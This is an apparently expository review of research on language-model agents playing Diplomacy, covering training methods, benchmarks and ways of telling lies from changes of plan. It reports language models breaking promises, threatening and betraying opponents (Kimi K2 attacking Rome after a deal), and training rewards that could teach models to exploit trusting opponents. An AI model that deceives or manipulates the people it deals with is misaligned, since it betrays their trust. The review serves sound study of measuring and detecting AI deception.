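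Practice helped all four language models tested. GPT-4's win rate rose from 1.5 percentage points below Cicero's to about 0.7 above it. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, started 2.3 points behind and almost caught up. Two Chinese models, Spark Desk and ERNIE Bot, finished 0.7 and 1.6 points behind.

In each case the improvement eventually levelled off. Guan and colleagues point out that the agent learns less from each new game as its memory fills up. The software may also retrieve several nearly identical past turns, which gives the model little extra information.

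### Did Richelieu beat Cicero?

The main comparison tested the full version of Richelieu in two line-ups, with powers assigned at random. The figures are again averages for each copy.

| | Wins | Draws with the most centres | Defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four Richelieus, three Ciceros** | | | |
| Richelieu | 6.83% | 8.63% | 44.60% |
| Cicero | 6.03% | 6.90% | 45.20% |
| **Three Richelieus, four Ciceros** | | | |
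| Richelieu | 6.70% | 8.30% | 44.23% |
| Cicero | 6.10% | 7.03% | 44.98% |

The differences are small, and Guan and colleagues give no margins of error. They say they typically averaged results over 1,000 games. If they did so for each line-up, Richelieu won 474 of the 2,000 games, and it would have won about 450 if the two agents were equally strong. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

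The evidence is stronger if draws count too. Richelieu won or finished with the most centres in about 1,070 games, compared with about 990 expected if the agents were equally strong. Luck would rarely produce a difference that large, so Richelieu probably had a slight advantage over Cicero in these games.

The study included no human players, so it does not show that Richelieu is better than Cicero at playing with people. Cicero learned from human messages and may have been worse at interpreting messages from GPT-4.

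Richelieu may also have been better able to adapt to its opponents. Guan and colleagues say that the agent can keep learning during tests, but they do not say whether it did so in these games. Cicero had no comparable memory of past games.

The paper also reports that Richelieu scored about 10% higher than Cicero at no-press Diplomacy and did better than five other programs. In games with messages, three copies of Richelieu played four copies of AutoGPT, a general-purpose program that lets a language model plan and carry out tasks. Each copy of Richelieu won 9.1% of games, compared with 1.6% for each copy of AutoGPT.

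Guan and colleagues emphasise that Richelieu did all this without the human games that Cicero learned from. But GPT-4 had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and the strategic advice in Richelieu's instructions drew on books about Diplomacy, so the agent did not have to discover alliances or the balance of power for itself.

### DipLLM: one unit at a time

In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained the language model itself. Their agent plays only no-press Diplomacy, in which players send no messages. It reads a written description of the board and writes orders.

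A language model that writes orders for all its units at once has to choose among an enormous number of combinations. Each unit has about 26 possible orders, so three units have more than 17,000 combinations and ten units have over 100 trillion. DipLLM instead chooses an order for one unit, adds that order to its instructions and moves on to the next unit.

In an example prompt, DipLLM plays Turkey and has already ordered an army in Bulgaria and a fleet in the Aegean to support a move from the Ionian Sea into Greece. It must now choose one of six orders for the Ionian fleet, including moves to Naples and Greece. Only the move to Greece uses the two supports.

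The probability of a complete set of orders is the product of the probabilities of these choices:

π(*a*¹, *a*², …, *a*ᴰ | *s*) = π(*a*¹ | *s*) × π(*a*² | *s*, *a*¹) × … × π(*a*ᴰ | *s*, *a*¹, …, *a*ᴰ⁻¹)

where *s* is the board position, *D* is the number of units and *a*ᵈ is the order for unit *d*.

### Training towards an equilibrium

DipLLM also needed examples of good play to learn from. Xu and colleagues generated them with DipNet, an older program that had learned by imitating human games. They recorded positions from DipNet's games and analysed them with a version of piKL, the method behind Cicero's planner. The resulting target policy gives each complete set of orders *a* a probability proportional to

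*w*(*a*) = τ(*a*)^β × exp(*Q*(*a*))

where *Q*(*a*) is again the expected value, τ is the anchor policy (here DipNet's) and β, set to 0.1, controls the pull towards it.

This formula scores complete sets of orders, but DipLLM chooses for one unit at a time, and the value of an attack depends on whether another unit will support it. To score a single order, the researchers add up the weights of all the complete sets that include it and the orders already chosen. Suppose a power has two armies and the weights are:

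| First army | Second army | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Supports the attack | 6 |
| Attacks | Holds | 1 |
| Holds | Supports the attack | 1 |
| Holds | Holds | 2 |

The weights add up to 10, so the target probability of a supported attack is 60%. If DipLLM chooses for the first army alone, attacking has a total weight of 7 and a probability of 70%. Once the first army is attacking, the second supports it with a probability of six in seven. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 60% again. Xu and colleagues prove that splitting up the decision this way does not change the target policy, for any number of units.

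Adding up every combination would take too long on a real board, so the researchers estimated each sum from the complete sets of orders that the search selected. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to make the recorded orders more likely, giving more weight to orders with higher estimated values. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and left the rest of the model fixed.

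The proof that this method approaches an equilibrium covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Seven-player Diplomacy may have many equilibria, and the method is not guaranteed to reach any of them.

DipLLM did not teach itself to play either. It learned from the search and from the games of DipNet, which had learned from people. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that DipLLM depends on data from other programs and suggest self-play as a better way to extend the method.

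### How well did DipLLM play?

Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM and four earlier programs in games where one agent faced six copies of another. DNVI is related to DORA and was first trained to imitate human games.

| Agent | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% |

To save time, the researchers ran these games without letting any agent search for better orders. Cicero therefore lacked the planning that gave it most of its strength, and it also played without messages. With Cicero's search turned back on, a single DipLLM among six Ciceros still won more than a seventh of its games. It also took only 10–20% as long as Cicero per turn.

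DipLLM can also use search, which raised its average score from 16.7% to 20.2% in a small extra test. The paper's text lists DipNet as the opponent, but the results table lists Cicero. Cicero seems more likely, because DipLLM scored 29.4% against DipNet without search elsewhere in the paper.

Xu and colleagues say DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much data as Cicero. They estimated that figure from how much each system used graphics processors, because the Cicero paper does not give an exact amount of data. The estimate also excludes the text that Llama 3 had already learned from and the human games used to train DipNet.

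Training DipLLM and DipNet further on the same games gives a more direct comparison of how much each improves. DipNet started ahead, but DipLLM overtook it after 100 games and led by 6.7 percentage points after 500.

Splitting the choice of orders into steps was essential. Against six copies of DipNet, a language model that chose all its orders at once scored 0.2% without training and 0.8% with it. Choosing one order at a time raised those scores to 9.9% and 29.4%.

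DipLLM also beat general-purpose models that had received no special training in Diplomacy. It averaged 60.7% in a group where OpenAI's o3-mini scored 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.6% and GPT-4o scored 3.7%. Those three models are now well behind the best available, so the result may not hold against current ones.

The study by Xu and colleagues raises doubts about Richelieu's no-press results. They built an agent that used Richelieu's methods of judging other players, setting sub-goals and reflecting on its plans, but it played so badly that they left it out of their main comparison. They do not mention giving it a memory of self-play games, so this was not a full test of Richelieu. But Richelieu's lead over Cicero in no-press games still lacks independent confirmation.

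### Reinforcement learning with messages

DipLLM learned which orders a search program would prefer. A language model can also learn directly from the results of its own games, including games with messages. Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* describes a December 2025 attempt to do this with Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba.

The model always played France, and copies of xAI's Grok-4-fast played the other six powers. It could send messages, look up the rules and legal orders, and keep a diary. The training method, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times, compares the results, and makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better attempts.

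France received:

- 1 point for each centre it gained, minus 1 for each it lost
- 0.2 points per phase for each centre above its starting three, or minus 0.2 for each below
- 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were planning their moves
- penalties for technical errors, for exceeding the length limit and for sending messages while players were retreating or adjusting their forces.

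After 95 hours and 3,184 games, France held an average of 4.87 centres, up from 3.93 at the start. Its average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01. Holding an extra 0.94 centres for all ten phases of a game would explain about 2.8 points of the increase in reward. Some of the rest may have come from sending more messages, since the model took almost twice as many steps per game.

The model improved at playing France against Grok-4-fast, but the training run stopped after 25 of 240 planned updates. Good Start Labs did not test the model against any other opponents, so the results do not show whether it became better at Diplomacy in general. Good Start Labs also warns that its figures describe training rather than performance on a benchmark.

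Alex Duffy, who runs Good Start Labs, says in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* (2026) that the American company Arcee is also using the same training environment, to train its Trinity models. Duffy also says that training on Diplomacy improved Qwen3-235B's results in other games and in customer-support tests. Those tests measure skill, not whether the model became more or less honest.

Training could also change how a model negotiates. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypotheses about how agents' messages change during training. Agents may increasingly build alliances by pointing to a common enemy, offer specific concessions in return for specific commitments, and analyse their opponents' motives. More explicit offers would make promises easier to check without making agents more likely to keep them.

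### Does anything reward keeping one's word?

None of the three agents received a reward for keeping its promises:

| | Richelieu | DipLLM | Diplomacy RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Memory | Model parameters | Model parameters |
| Learns from | Games between its own copies | DipNet's games, analysed by search | Its own games against Grok-4-fast |
| Measure of success | Whether a sub-goal helped it towards winning | Expected value of orders, with a pull towards DipNet's play | Centres and number of messages |
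| Can send messages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward for keeping promises | None | None | None |

DipLLM makes no written promises, so the issue arises only for the other two. Richelieu tracks whether other players tell the truth, but its own honesty does not affect the scores in its memory. If a lie helps it reach a sub-goal, the memory will record the plan as successful, and Richelieu could retrieve it in a later game as an example to follow.

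Good Start Labs' model earned 0.02 points for each message, whether it was honest, misleading or pointless. Fifty messages earned as much as capturing one centre. This encouraged the model to send messages but did not directly reward honesty.

An agent could still learn to keep its promises if other players punish it for breaking them, as DeepMind's learned deviator did. But that agent played long games against opponents that always retaliated. Good Start Labs' games lasted only ten phases, which cover the first few years of a Diplomacy game. A model that broke a promise near the end would gain a centre, and the game would be over before the lost trust could hurt it.

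The opponents, played by Grok-4-fast, did not learn during the run, so if they tended to believe false promises, the model being trained could benefit from the same trick in every game. This kind of training might unintentionally produce a model that exploits trusting opponents. Good Start Labs did not report how often its model lied or broke a promise, so it is unclear whether this happened.

If software could check promises, developers could make the reward depend on whether agents keep them. Softmax has built a Diplomacy-like game in which players can attach formal pledges to their messages, such as keeping the peace, staying out of a province or supporting another power. The software records any broken pledge as a stab, and a training program could subtract points for each stab.

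A penalty for broken pledges alone might teach an agent to avoid making pledges. A bonus for every pledge it kept might lead it to promise only what it was going to do anyway. Either way, the agent could still mislead others in ordinary messages. A better reward might count only pledges that another player relied on, but the software would have to work out what that player would have done without the pledge.

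### Does practice against copies help with strangers?

Through self-play, DORA learned habits that players outside its training did not share, but results in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* suggest that the starting point of self-play also matters. A single DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, which had learned from human games. A related agent that started from human play and then improved through self-play scored 36.3% in the same test.

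But that agent scored only 3.2% against six DORAs. Starting from human games had helped it play with other human-like agents, but not with all unfamiliar agents.

Self-play can also leave weaknesses that ordinary opponents don't find. DORA beat top human players in the two-player version of the game, but when *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* trained an exploiter specifically against it, the exploiter won 90.5% of their games. When DORA was given extra search during play, the exploiter still won 85.8%.

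Richelieu has an advantage over DORA because its language model was trained on English text, including writing about human strategy. Its wins over AutoGPT and its results against Cicero show that its skills carry over to opponents other than its own copies. But every game in those tests included at least three copies of Richelieu, which may have cooperated more easily with each other than with other agents. A game with only one copy of Richelieu among the seven players would be a harder test.

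Guan and colleagues also found that Richelieu, using GPT-4, identified relationships correctly 86% of the time and other players' sub-goals 75% of the time. But all seven players were running Richelieu, four with GPT-4 and three with Llama 3. They all chose their aims through the same steps, which probably made them easier to predict than people or other kinds of agents.

DipLLM played well against six unfamiliar opponents at a time. However, most of those opponents had learned from human games, and DipLLM had learned from the play of DipNet, which was also trained on human games, so the opponents may have shared many of DipLLM's habits. DipLLM also never had to interpret messages from unfamiliar players or decide whether to believe them.

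Diplodocus, whose training kept it close to human play, shows that an agent can stay compatible with people and still discover new ideas. Markus Zijlstra says in Dharna and colleagues' collection that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid, and that he cautiously adopted some of them. There are no published results from games between people and Richelieu, DipLLM or Good Start Labs' model.

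## How can any language model be made to play, and how well does it do?

Richelieu relied on a memory of practice games, and DipLLM and Good Start Labs' model needed training. Duffy and colleagues wanted any language model to be able to play full-press Diplomacy without such a memory or training, so they wrote a harness, software that turns the board into text, passes messages between players and submits their orders. With it, a 24-billion-parameter model can finish a game for about $1.

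General-purpose models had struggled with the game a few months earlier. In March 2025, *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models as France against six powers that never moved or built units. There were no messages, and France had 20 game years to win. Only three models won: o1-preview in seven years, o1 in ten and GPT-4o in sixteen. A human player took eight. DeepSeek-R1 finished with 16 centres, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 9 and GPT-4o mini with 6.

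France still needed supported attacks to dislodge these passive units. Yao and colleagues found that nearly all models could say which provinces were next to each other, but the models did much worse when asked which provinces a power could attack and how many supporting units it would need.

### Turning the board into text

Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025) describes similar trouble with the new harness. The first version gave the models tables of every territory, unit and possible move, which grew longer each turn. Games froze, and the models gave what looked like random orders, many of them illegal. Sam Paech, one of the developers, asked whether a person could play from the same text. A person could not, so the team replaced the tables with plain summaries of who held what and which moves mattered.

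The harness now works out much of what a person would look up on the map. For a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, for example, the text lists:

- the neighbouring provinces, which are Armenia, the Black Sea and Rumania
- the nearest foreign units and the route to each, such as a Turkish fleet in Ankara that is two moves away through Armenia
- the nearest centres that Russia does not own, and who owns them
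- the fleet's legal orders, and which units could support each one.

Some of those supporting units belong to other powers. The Turkish fleet in Ankara could support the Russian fleet into Armenia, so the list shows Russia what it might ask Turkey for. But according to the instructions for writing orders, the list leaves out support for other powers' units, which the model can work out for itself. Supporting an ally therefore takes more reasoning than supporting one's own attack.

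The harness also does some of the reasoning that most models in SPIN-Bench did poorly, so a good result reflects both the model and the software that prepares its information.

### From messages to orders

A turn has five steps:

1. **Negotiation.** All the models write their messages at the same time, to one player or to everyone. The main tests allowed three rounds per turn.
2. **Diary.** Each model privately summarises what the players agreed. It also states which orders it plans to give and whether it intends to keep its agreements.
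3. **Relationships.** It labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally, which the software records as a number from −2 to 2.
4. **Orders.** It reads the board, its legal orders and its recent diary entries, explains its reasoning and gives an order for each unit.
5. **Error recovery.** If a model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an unreadable or illegal answer, the software asks again. If that fails, the unit holds or the player sends no message.

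The diary instructions warn the model that it will not see the full conversation when it writes its orders. If the model leaves a promise out of its summary, it may break the promise simply because it has no record of it. Researchers can also compare the intentions stated in the diary with the model's messages.

Duffy and colleagues used short, basic instructions for their main tests because they did not want to influence how the models played. But even these instructions tell each power to "expand aggressively" and to avoid holding. They set 18 centres as the goal and add, "Nothing else will do." A model that attacks its neighbours is therefore partly following instructions.

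### Scoring a game

Few games between language models end in a quick win, so the researchers needed a score that also separates the losers. They defined

Game Score = *Y* + *C* + *W* × (*Y*ₘₐₓ − *Y*ᵥᵢₙ)

where:

- *Y* is the year in which the power was eliminated, or the final year allowed if it never was
- *C* is the number of centres it held at that point
- *W* is 1 if it won and 0 if it did not
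- *Y*ₘₐₓ is the final year allowed, and *Y*ᵥᵢₙ is the year of the win.

The years cannot be calendar years, because a survivor with eight centres would then score 1,933, and the published averages lie between 29 and 41. Counting 1901 as year 1 makes 1925, the last year of the main tests, year 25:

| Result | Years | Centres | Bonus | Game Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
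| Survives to 1925 with 8 centres | 25 | 8 | 0 | 33 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 | 18 | 10 | 53 |

A surviving power can score at most 42 without winning, so any win beats any other result. But 25 of those points come from survival alone. A power that holds only two centres until 1925 scores 27, more than half as much as one that wins in 1915.

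This scoring also makes the game slightly general-sum. If all seven powers survive, nobody wins, and every centre has an owner, the scores add up to 209. If one power is eliminated in 1910, the others take its centres, but nobody receives the 15 points the eliminated power would have earned by surviving. Softmax's version of the game avoids this by using each power's share of the centres as its score in unfinished games, so eight centres would earn about 24% and the total would always be 100%. The difference probably had little effect on how the models played in Duffy and colleagues' tests, because the models' instructions mentioned only the 18 centres.

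Game Score does not measure how a player reached its result. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) criticises much of the research on language models for focusing on how games end. It uses a language model to classify the tactics in players' messages and examines how those tactics relate to success.

### Which models scored highest?

In the main benchmark, the model being tested always played France. Six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model from Mistral with 24 billion parameters, played the other powers. Each tested model played 20 games. Keeping the country and opponents the same reduced the effect of luck, which is large in Diplomacy.

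The table compares the results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

| Model | Game Score | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
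| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The paper mentions 13 benchmarked models in one place and 16 evaluated models in another, but its ranking contains only these 12. The margins appear to be 95% confidence intervals, since reading them that way reproduces the paper's statistical test for o3 and Kimi K2.

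On that reading, the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones but does not rank the strong ones. Luck could explain the gap between o3 in first place and Llama 3.3 in sixth, but the gap between those six models and the bottom five is much too large to be luck. o3 almost certainly won some games outright, because to average 41.2 without winning, it would have needed to finish with about 16 centres per game.

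Duffy and colleagues report a correlation of 0.651 between Game Score and Arena rating, which can be reproduced from the scores of the 12 models in the table. They take this as evidence that the benchmark reflects general ability. With so few models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. They also say that larger models did better, but this is only a rough tendency. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, outscored Qwen3, with 235 billion.

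Testing a model cost from $15 for Mistral Small to $250 for o3, or 75 cents to $12.50 per game. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Most models made more mistakes as they gained units, but o3 and its more expensive version, o3-pro, hardly did. Many of the smaller models ordered more than half their units to hold, and few models except the largest made much use of support or convoys.

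Newer models and a better description of the board may both have contributed to the progress since SPIN-Bench. Their effects are hard to separate because no model appears in both rankings. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

### What weak opponents leave out

A high score in this benchmark means that a model can beat six copies of a small model from one starting position, France. The games between copies of Cicero showed that France is a good country to play. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest testing all seven powers against more varied opponents.

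Two games with Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, suggest that the choice of opponents matters. In the first, Kimi K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In the autumn of 1906, France demanded that Italy pull back two armies and threatened to invade if it refused. In return, France would move an army into Tuscany, next to Rome, and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy did everything France asked. In the spring of 1908, France used the army in Tuscany to attack Rome.

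In the second game, Kimi K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople, a Turkish home centre, in return for a ceasefire. Turkey could have defended itself but agreed, and Russia then attacked Ankara too. By autumn 1905, Turkey had only a fleet in Syria. Russia asked it to disband the fleet, promising an honourable exit and no harassment in future games. Turkey accepted and passed on information about Italy's plans.

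Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi K2 dominates weaker models and submits to stronger ones. But Kimi K2 also had the larger army in the first of the two games and was under attack in the second, and any player might threaten when strong and bargain when weak. To separate the two explanations, researchers could place Kimi K2 in the same position against each opponent.

### Replaying a single turn

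The harness has a mode for this kind of comparison, which Duffy and colleagues call Critical State Analysis. They save a position from a game, change one thing, such as the instructions, and replay the phase 30 to 120 times. This uses about one-eightieth of the text of the same number of full games played to 1930. With a small model, 120 replays cost less than $10.

They used it to find out why models gave so many orders that failed. Devstral-Small played all seven powers from a saved position under different instructions. Three changes increased the share of orders that succeeded:

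- repeating the legal moves in a short list after the detailed description
- explaining support orders and giving 12 examples
- leaving out the record of earlier orders.

The second change was supposed to explain support orders, but it had little effect on them and mostly improved ordinary moves. The third helped because orders from previous turns tended to influence the models. Using all three changes together worked best.

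Leaving out past orders could have a drawback that this test would not detect. Those orders show what the other powers actually did, so they are the best evidence that a partner has broken an agreement. Without them, a model depends on its diary to remember a betrayal. In Welfare Diplomacy, copies of GPT-4 already gave too much weight to promises and too little to movements on the board.

Replaying one phase is useful for studying immediate effects, and the researchers also used it to compare ways of persuading hostile powers. It is less suitable for judging whether a betrayal was wise, because the attacker may gain at once, while the lost trust and any retaliation come in later turns.

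### Telling the models to attack

The models' habit of holding was a larger problem than illegal orders. A power that always holds never captures a centre. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly forceful sets of instructions and measured how often Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, ordered its units to hold:

| Instructions | Example of the wording | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "Avoid passive hold moves" | 58.9% |
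| Version 1 | "Support YOUR OWN attacks first" | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" | 24.1% |

Version 3 also told the model to name the centres it was going to capture, and required at least one. Under these instructions, moves made up 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders. The success rate of moves also rose with each version for every model tested.

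The new instructions also improved results. Playing France, Devstral-Small won three of ten games with the baseline instructions. With version 3, it won nine of ten and captured nearly twice as many centres. If the instructions made no difference, a gap in wins that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50.

Version 3 is bad advice if taken literally, because an army sometimes has to hold to protect a centre. It worked because the models were holding far too often and their opponents did not punish reckless attacks. If every player used it, they would not all benefit equally, since only one power can win.

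Stronger models also responded to the wording. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025) reports 20-game tests, again with France facing weaker opponents. GPT-5 played poorly with the basic instructions but became a strong contender with the aggressive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the basic instructions, and o3 did best overall.

Different instructions may change how models rank and how much they cooperate. Version 1 told models to support their own attacks before those of their allies, so a model that rarely helped others under it may have been following instructions.

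### Do friendships hold o3 back?

Powers usually rate a player less favourably as its army grows, so Duffy and colleagues used the relationship labels to compare how other powers rated each model at the same army size. o3 and Kimi K2 were the two highest-scoring models, but other powers viewed o3 much more favourably, even though it usually built a large army.

The researchers suggested that this popularity might weaken o3's play by making it less likely to take centres from friendly powers. To test this, they reran o3 on the France benchmark without messages. Its lead over Kimi K2 rose from 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.79), to 3.1 points, which was (*p* = 0.021). They describe o3 as stronger when "unconstrained by negotiated obligations".

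These results do not establish that messages changed the gap. A significant result in one test and a non-significant result in another can easily come from the same underlying difference. The relevant comparison is between the two gaps, which differ by 2.45 points. If both tests used 20 games per model, the reported *p*-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +8 for that difference. Luck alone would produce a difference at least this large nearly four times in ten.

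Even if the difference were reliable, the lead could have grown because o3 played better without messages or because Kimi K2 played worse, perhaps because it could no longer win concessions with threats. The labels also show how other powers rated o3, while the hypothesis is about how o3 treated them. As most models gain centres, they increasingly label everyone else an enemy, even when the others remain more neutral towards them. Friendly ratings from Devstral-Small therefore do not show that o3 considered itself bound by a friendship.

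Yao and colleagues had made a more direct comparison, testing the same model with and without messages. In games where language models shared out all seven powers, they recorded how many centres the tested model held at the end:

| Agents in the game | Powers played by the tested model | o1: without → with messages | GPT-4o: without → with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 |
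| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 |
| 4 | Russia | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 |
| 5 | Germany | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 |

In every line-up, o1 held far fewer centres when agents could exchange messages than when they couldn't, while GPT-4o held fewer in only one. Yao and colleagues suggest that so much conversation disrupted o1's planning. If so, more of its orders should have failed, but its moves succeeded at least as often with messages as without. In the four-agent games, for example, its success rate rose from 70% to 85%.

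Another possibility is that messages helped the other players unite against o1. That could explain the results in games with three or more agents, but not in the two-agent game, where GPT-4o controlled all four opposing powers and could coordinate them without messages.

A third explanation, restraint, has some support. In a separate game between six models, o1 sent more than nine messages promoting peace for every one that encouraged conflict, the highest ratio of the six. A model that keeps proposing peace might also pass up attacks. However, Yao and colleagues ran only one game with messages and one without for each line-up, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

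A better test would be to save positions in which o3 can safely take a neighbour's centre, then replay them with friendly messages, hostile messages or none. If friendship restrains o3, it should attack less often after friendly messages. Full games could also answer the question, but researchers would need far more than 20 per model. If the true difference between the two gaps is 2.45 points, detecting it reliably would take about 200 games per model, both with and without messages. For o3, just the games with messages would cost roughly $2,500.

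## How can a lie be told from a change of plan?

When a power breaks a promise, its orders do not show whether it lied or changed its plan later. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separate the two cases by comparing what a player privately plans, what it announces and what it then does. For England's promise to support Germany's attack on Prussia, there are four possibilities:

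| England's plan when it promises support | England's final orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support Germany | Support Germany | Honest, promise kept |
| Support Germany | Sail into Berlin | Change of plan, promise broken |
| Sail into Berlin | Sail into Berlin | Lie, promise broken |
| Sail into Berlin | Support Germany | Lie, promise kept |

In the last case, England lies about its plan but then changes its mind and does what it said. Anyone who counts only broken promises will miss that lie and count the honest change of plan as a lie.

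The difficulty is finding out what the sender was planning. As evidence, researchers have used the sender's own labels, the sender's private notes or reasoning, and estimates of what the sender stood to gain by deceiving.

### Asking the senders

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, recorded 12 online games between people. Players messaged each other through a chat program that required them to mark each message as true or as a lie before sending it. The recipient then marked whether they believed it.

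The players exchanged 17,289 messages and marked about 5% of them as lies when sending them. In the two games set aside for testing, recipients caught only 42 of 207 lies, or about one in five. The paper's claim that people spot 93.9% of lies does not fit this count. That figure is probably the share of all messages, true and false, that recipients judged correctly.

The researchers trained a program to detect lies from the conversation and the two powers' relative strength. It caught 38 of the same 207 lies, only ten of which the players had also caught. Both missed 137. Players did better when they could check a claim with someone else in the game, while the program was better at detecting lies that relied on vague excuses or promises of long alliances.

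In one game, Italy persuaded England to turn on its long-standing ally Germany, then attacked England. When the four remaining powers joined forces, Italy told each of them that it would accept a five-way draw. The four powers marked these messages as true, and Italy then eliminated Austria. Italy's orders show that it broke its promise, but the evidence that the promise was a lie when Italy made it comes from Italy's own labels.

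The main strength of these labels is that senders choose them before anyone knows what will happen next, so a later change of plan cannot affect them. But the labels depend on players being honest with the researchers and agreeing on what a lie is. Peskov and colleagues also paid $10 to the player with the most successful lies in each game, which gave players a reason to mark too many messages as lies. The researchers watched for this and found that no player marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies.

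This method is hard to use with programs. In the games against Cicero, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* collected labels for people's messages but not for Cicero's. A language model could label its own messages, but the labels would come from the system whose honesty is in doubt.

### Estimating what a lie would gain

*Should I Trust You?* describes CTRL-D ("counterfactual RL against deception"), a method that looks for offers that are too good to be true and needs no access to the sender's thoughts. It uses the part of Cicero that estimates how well each power will do after a given set of orders. The method is counterfactual because it compares orders that the players might give, whether or not they do.

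Suppose player *j* makes an offer to player *i*. Let âᵢ and âⱼ be the orders in the offer, and aᵢ and aⱼ the orders the two players might give instead. CTRL-D calculates three values:

- Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), which is what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender is honest
- Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), which is what the recipient loses if it accepts and the sender betrays it
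- Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), which is what the sender gains if the recipient falls for the offer.

Here *u* is the estimated future reward. In England's offer to Germany, the estimates might look like this, as shares of the final score:

| | Germany attacks Prussia | Germany guards Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| **England supports the attack** | Germany 18%, England 15% | Germany 15%, England 14% |
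| **England sails for Berlin** | Germany 10%, England 20% | Germany 14%, England 14% |

The bait is 18 − 15 = 3 points, the switch is 18 − 10 = 8, and the edge is 20 − 14 = 6. All three are positive, so the offer is tempting for Germany, dangerous if false, and profitable for England to break.

To apply this to real messages, CTRL-D first translates each one into the moves it proposes. It then gives the three values and the message's text to a small neural network, which classifies the message as a lie or not.

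The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from Peskov and colleagues' games. The senders had marked 80 of these messages as lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies (95% precision), but it missed the other 61 lies. For comparison, the researchers asked Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to judge the same messages. It flagged 45.5% of them, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies, which is only slightly better than the 8% expected from picking messages at random.

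CTRL-D missed 61 lies, mainly because they did not propose a specific move; 41 of them contained no proposal that it could analyse. Any method that relies on moves will have this problem, because only 286 of the 842 lies in the full dataset were about moves, according to a simple keyword search. In others, players pretended to be loyal, made up excuses or hid information.

The high precision should also be treated with some caution. The training and test messages came from the same 12 games, so the network may have learned the habits of particular players. The network also took the wording of each message as input, and the main comparison does not separate the effect of the wording from that of the three values.

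A deeper limit of CTRL-D is that its three values measure the temptation to lie, and an honest player can face the same temptation as a liar. In the only true message it flagged, Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a Russian move if Russia kept its Baltic fleet away. Germany could have gained by breaking the promise but kept it.

The researchers also ran CTRL-D on messages from Meta's collection of 40,000 games. It flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of the flags. The senders had not labeled these messages, so the reviewers compared each promise with the sender's final orders. The second test therefore measured how well CTRL-D finds broken promises, including promises the sender meant to keep.

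### How often do language models break promises?

Duffy and colleagues measured broken promises by four language models, each of which played France in eight games run through their harness. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, keeping the clearest if there were several. A second copy compared each promise with France's next orders.

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2%, and Kimi K2 the largest, 51.2%. The rates varied widely with the type of promise:

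| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| To stay neutral | 10.4% | 25.3% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| To attack together | 59.8% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| To support | 65.8% | 74.4% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

These figures are not comparable with Cicero's rate of under 1%, which was a share of all its messages rather than of its promises.

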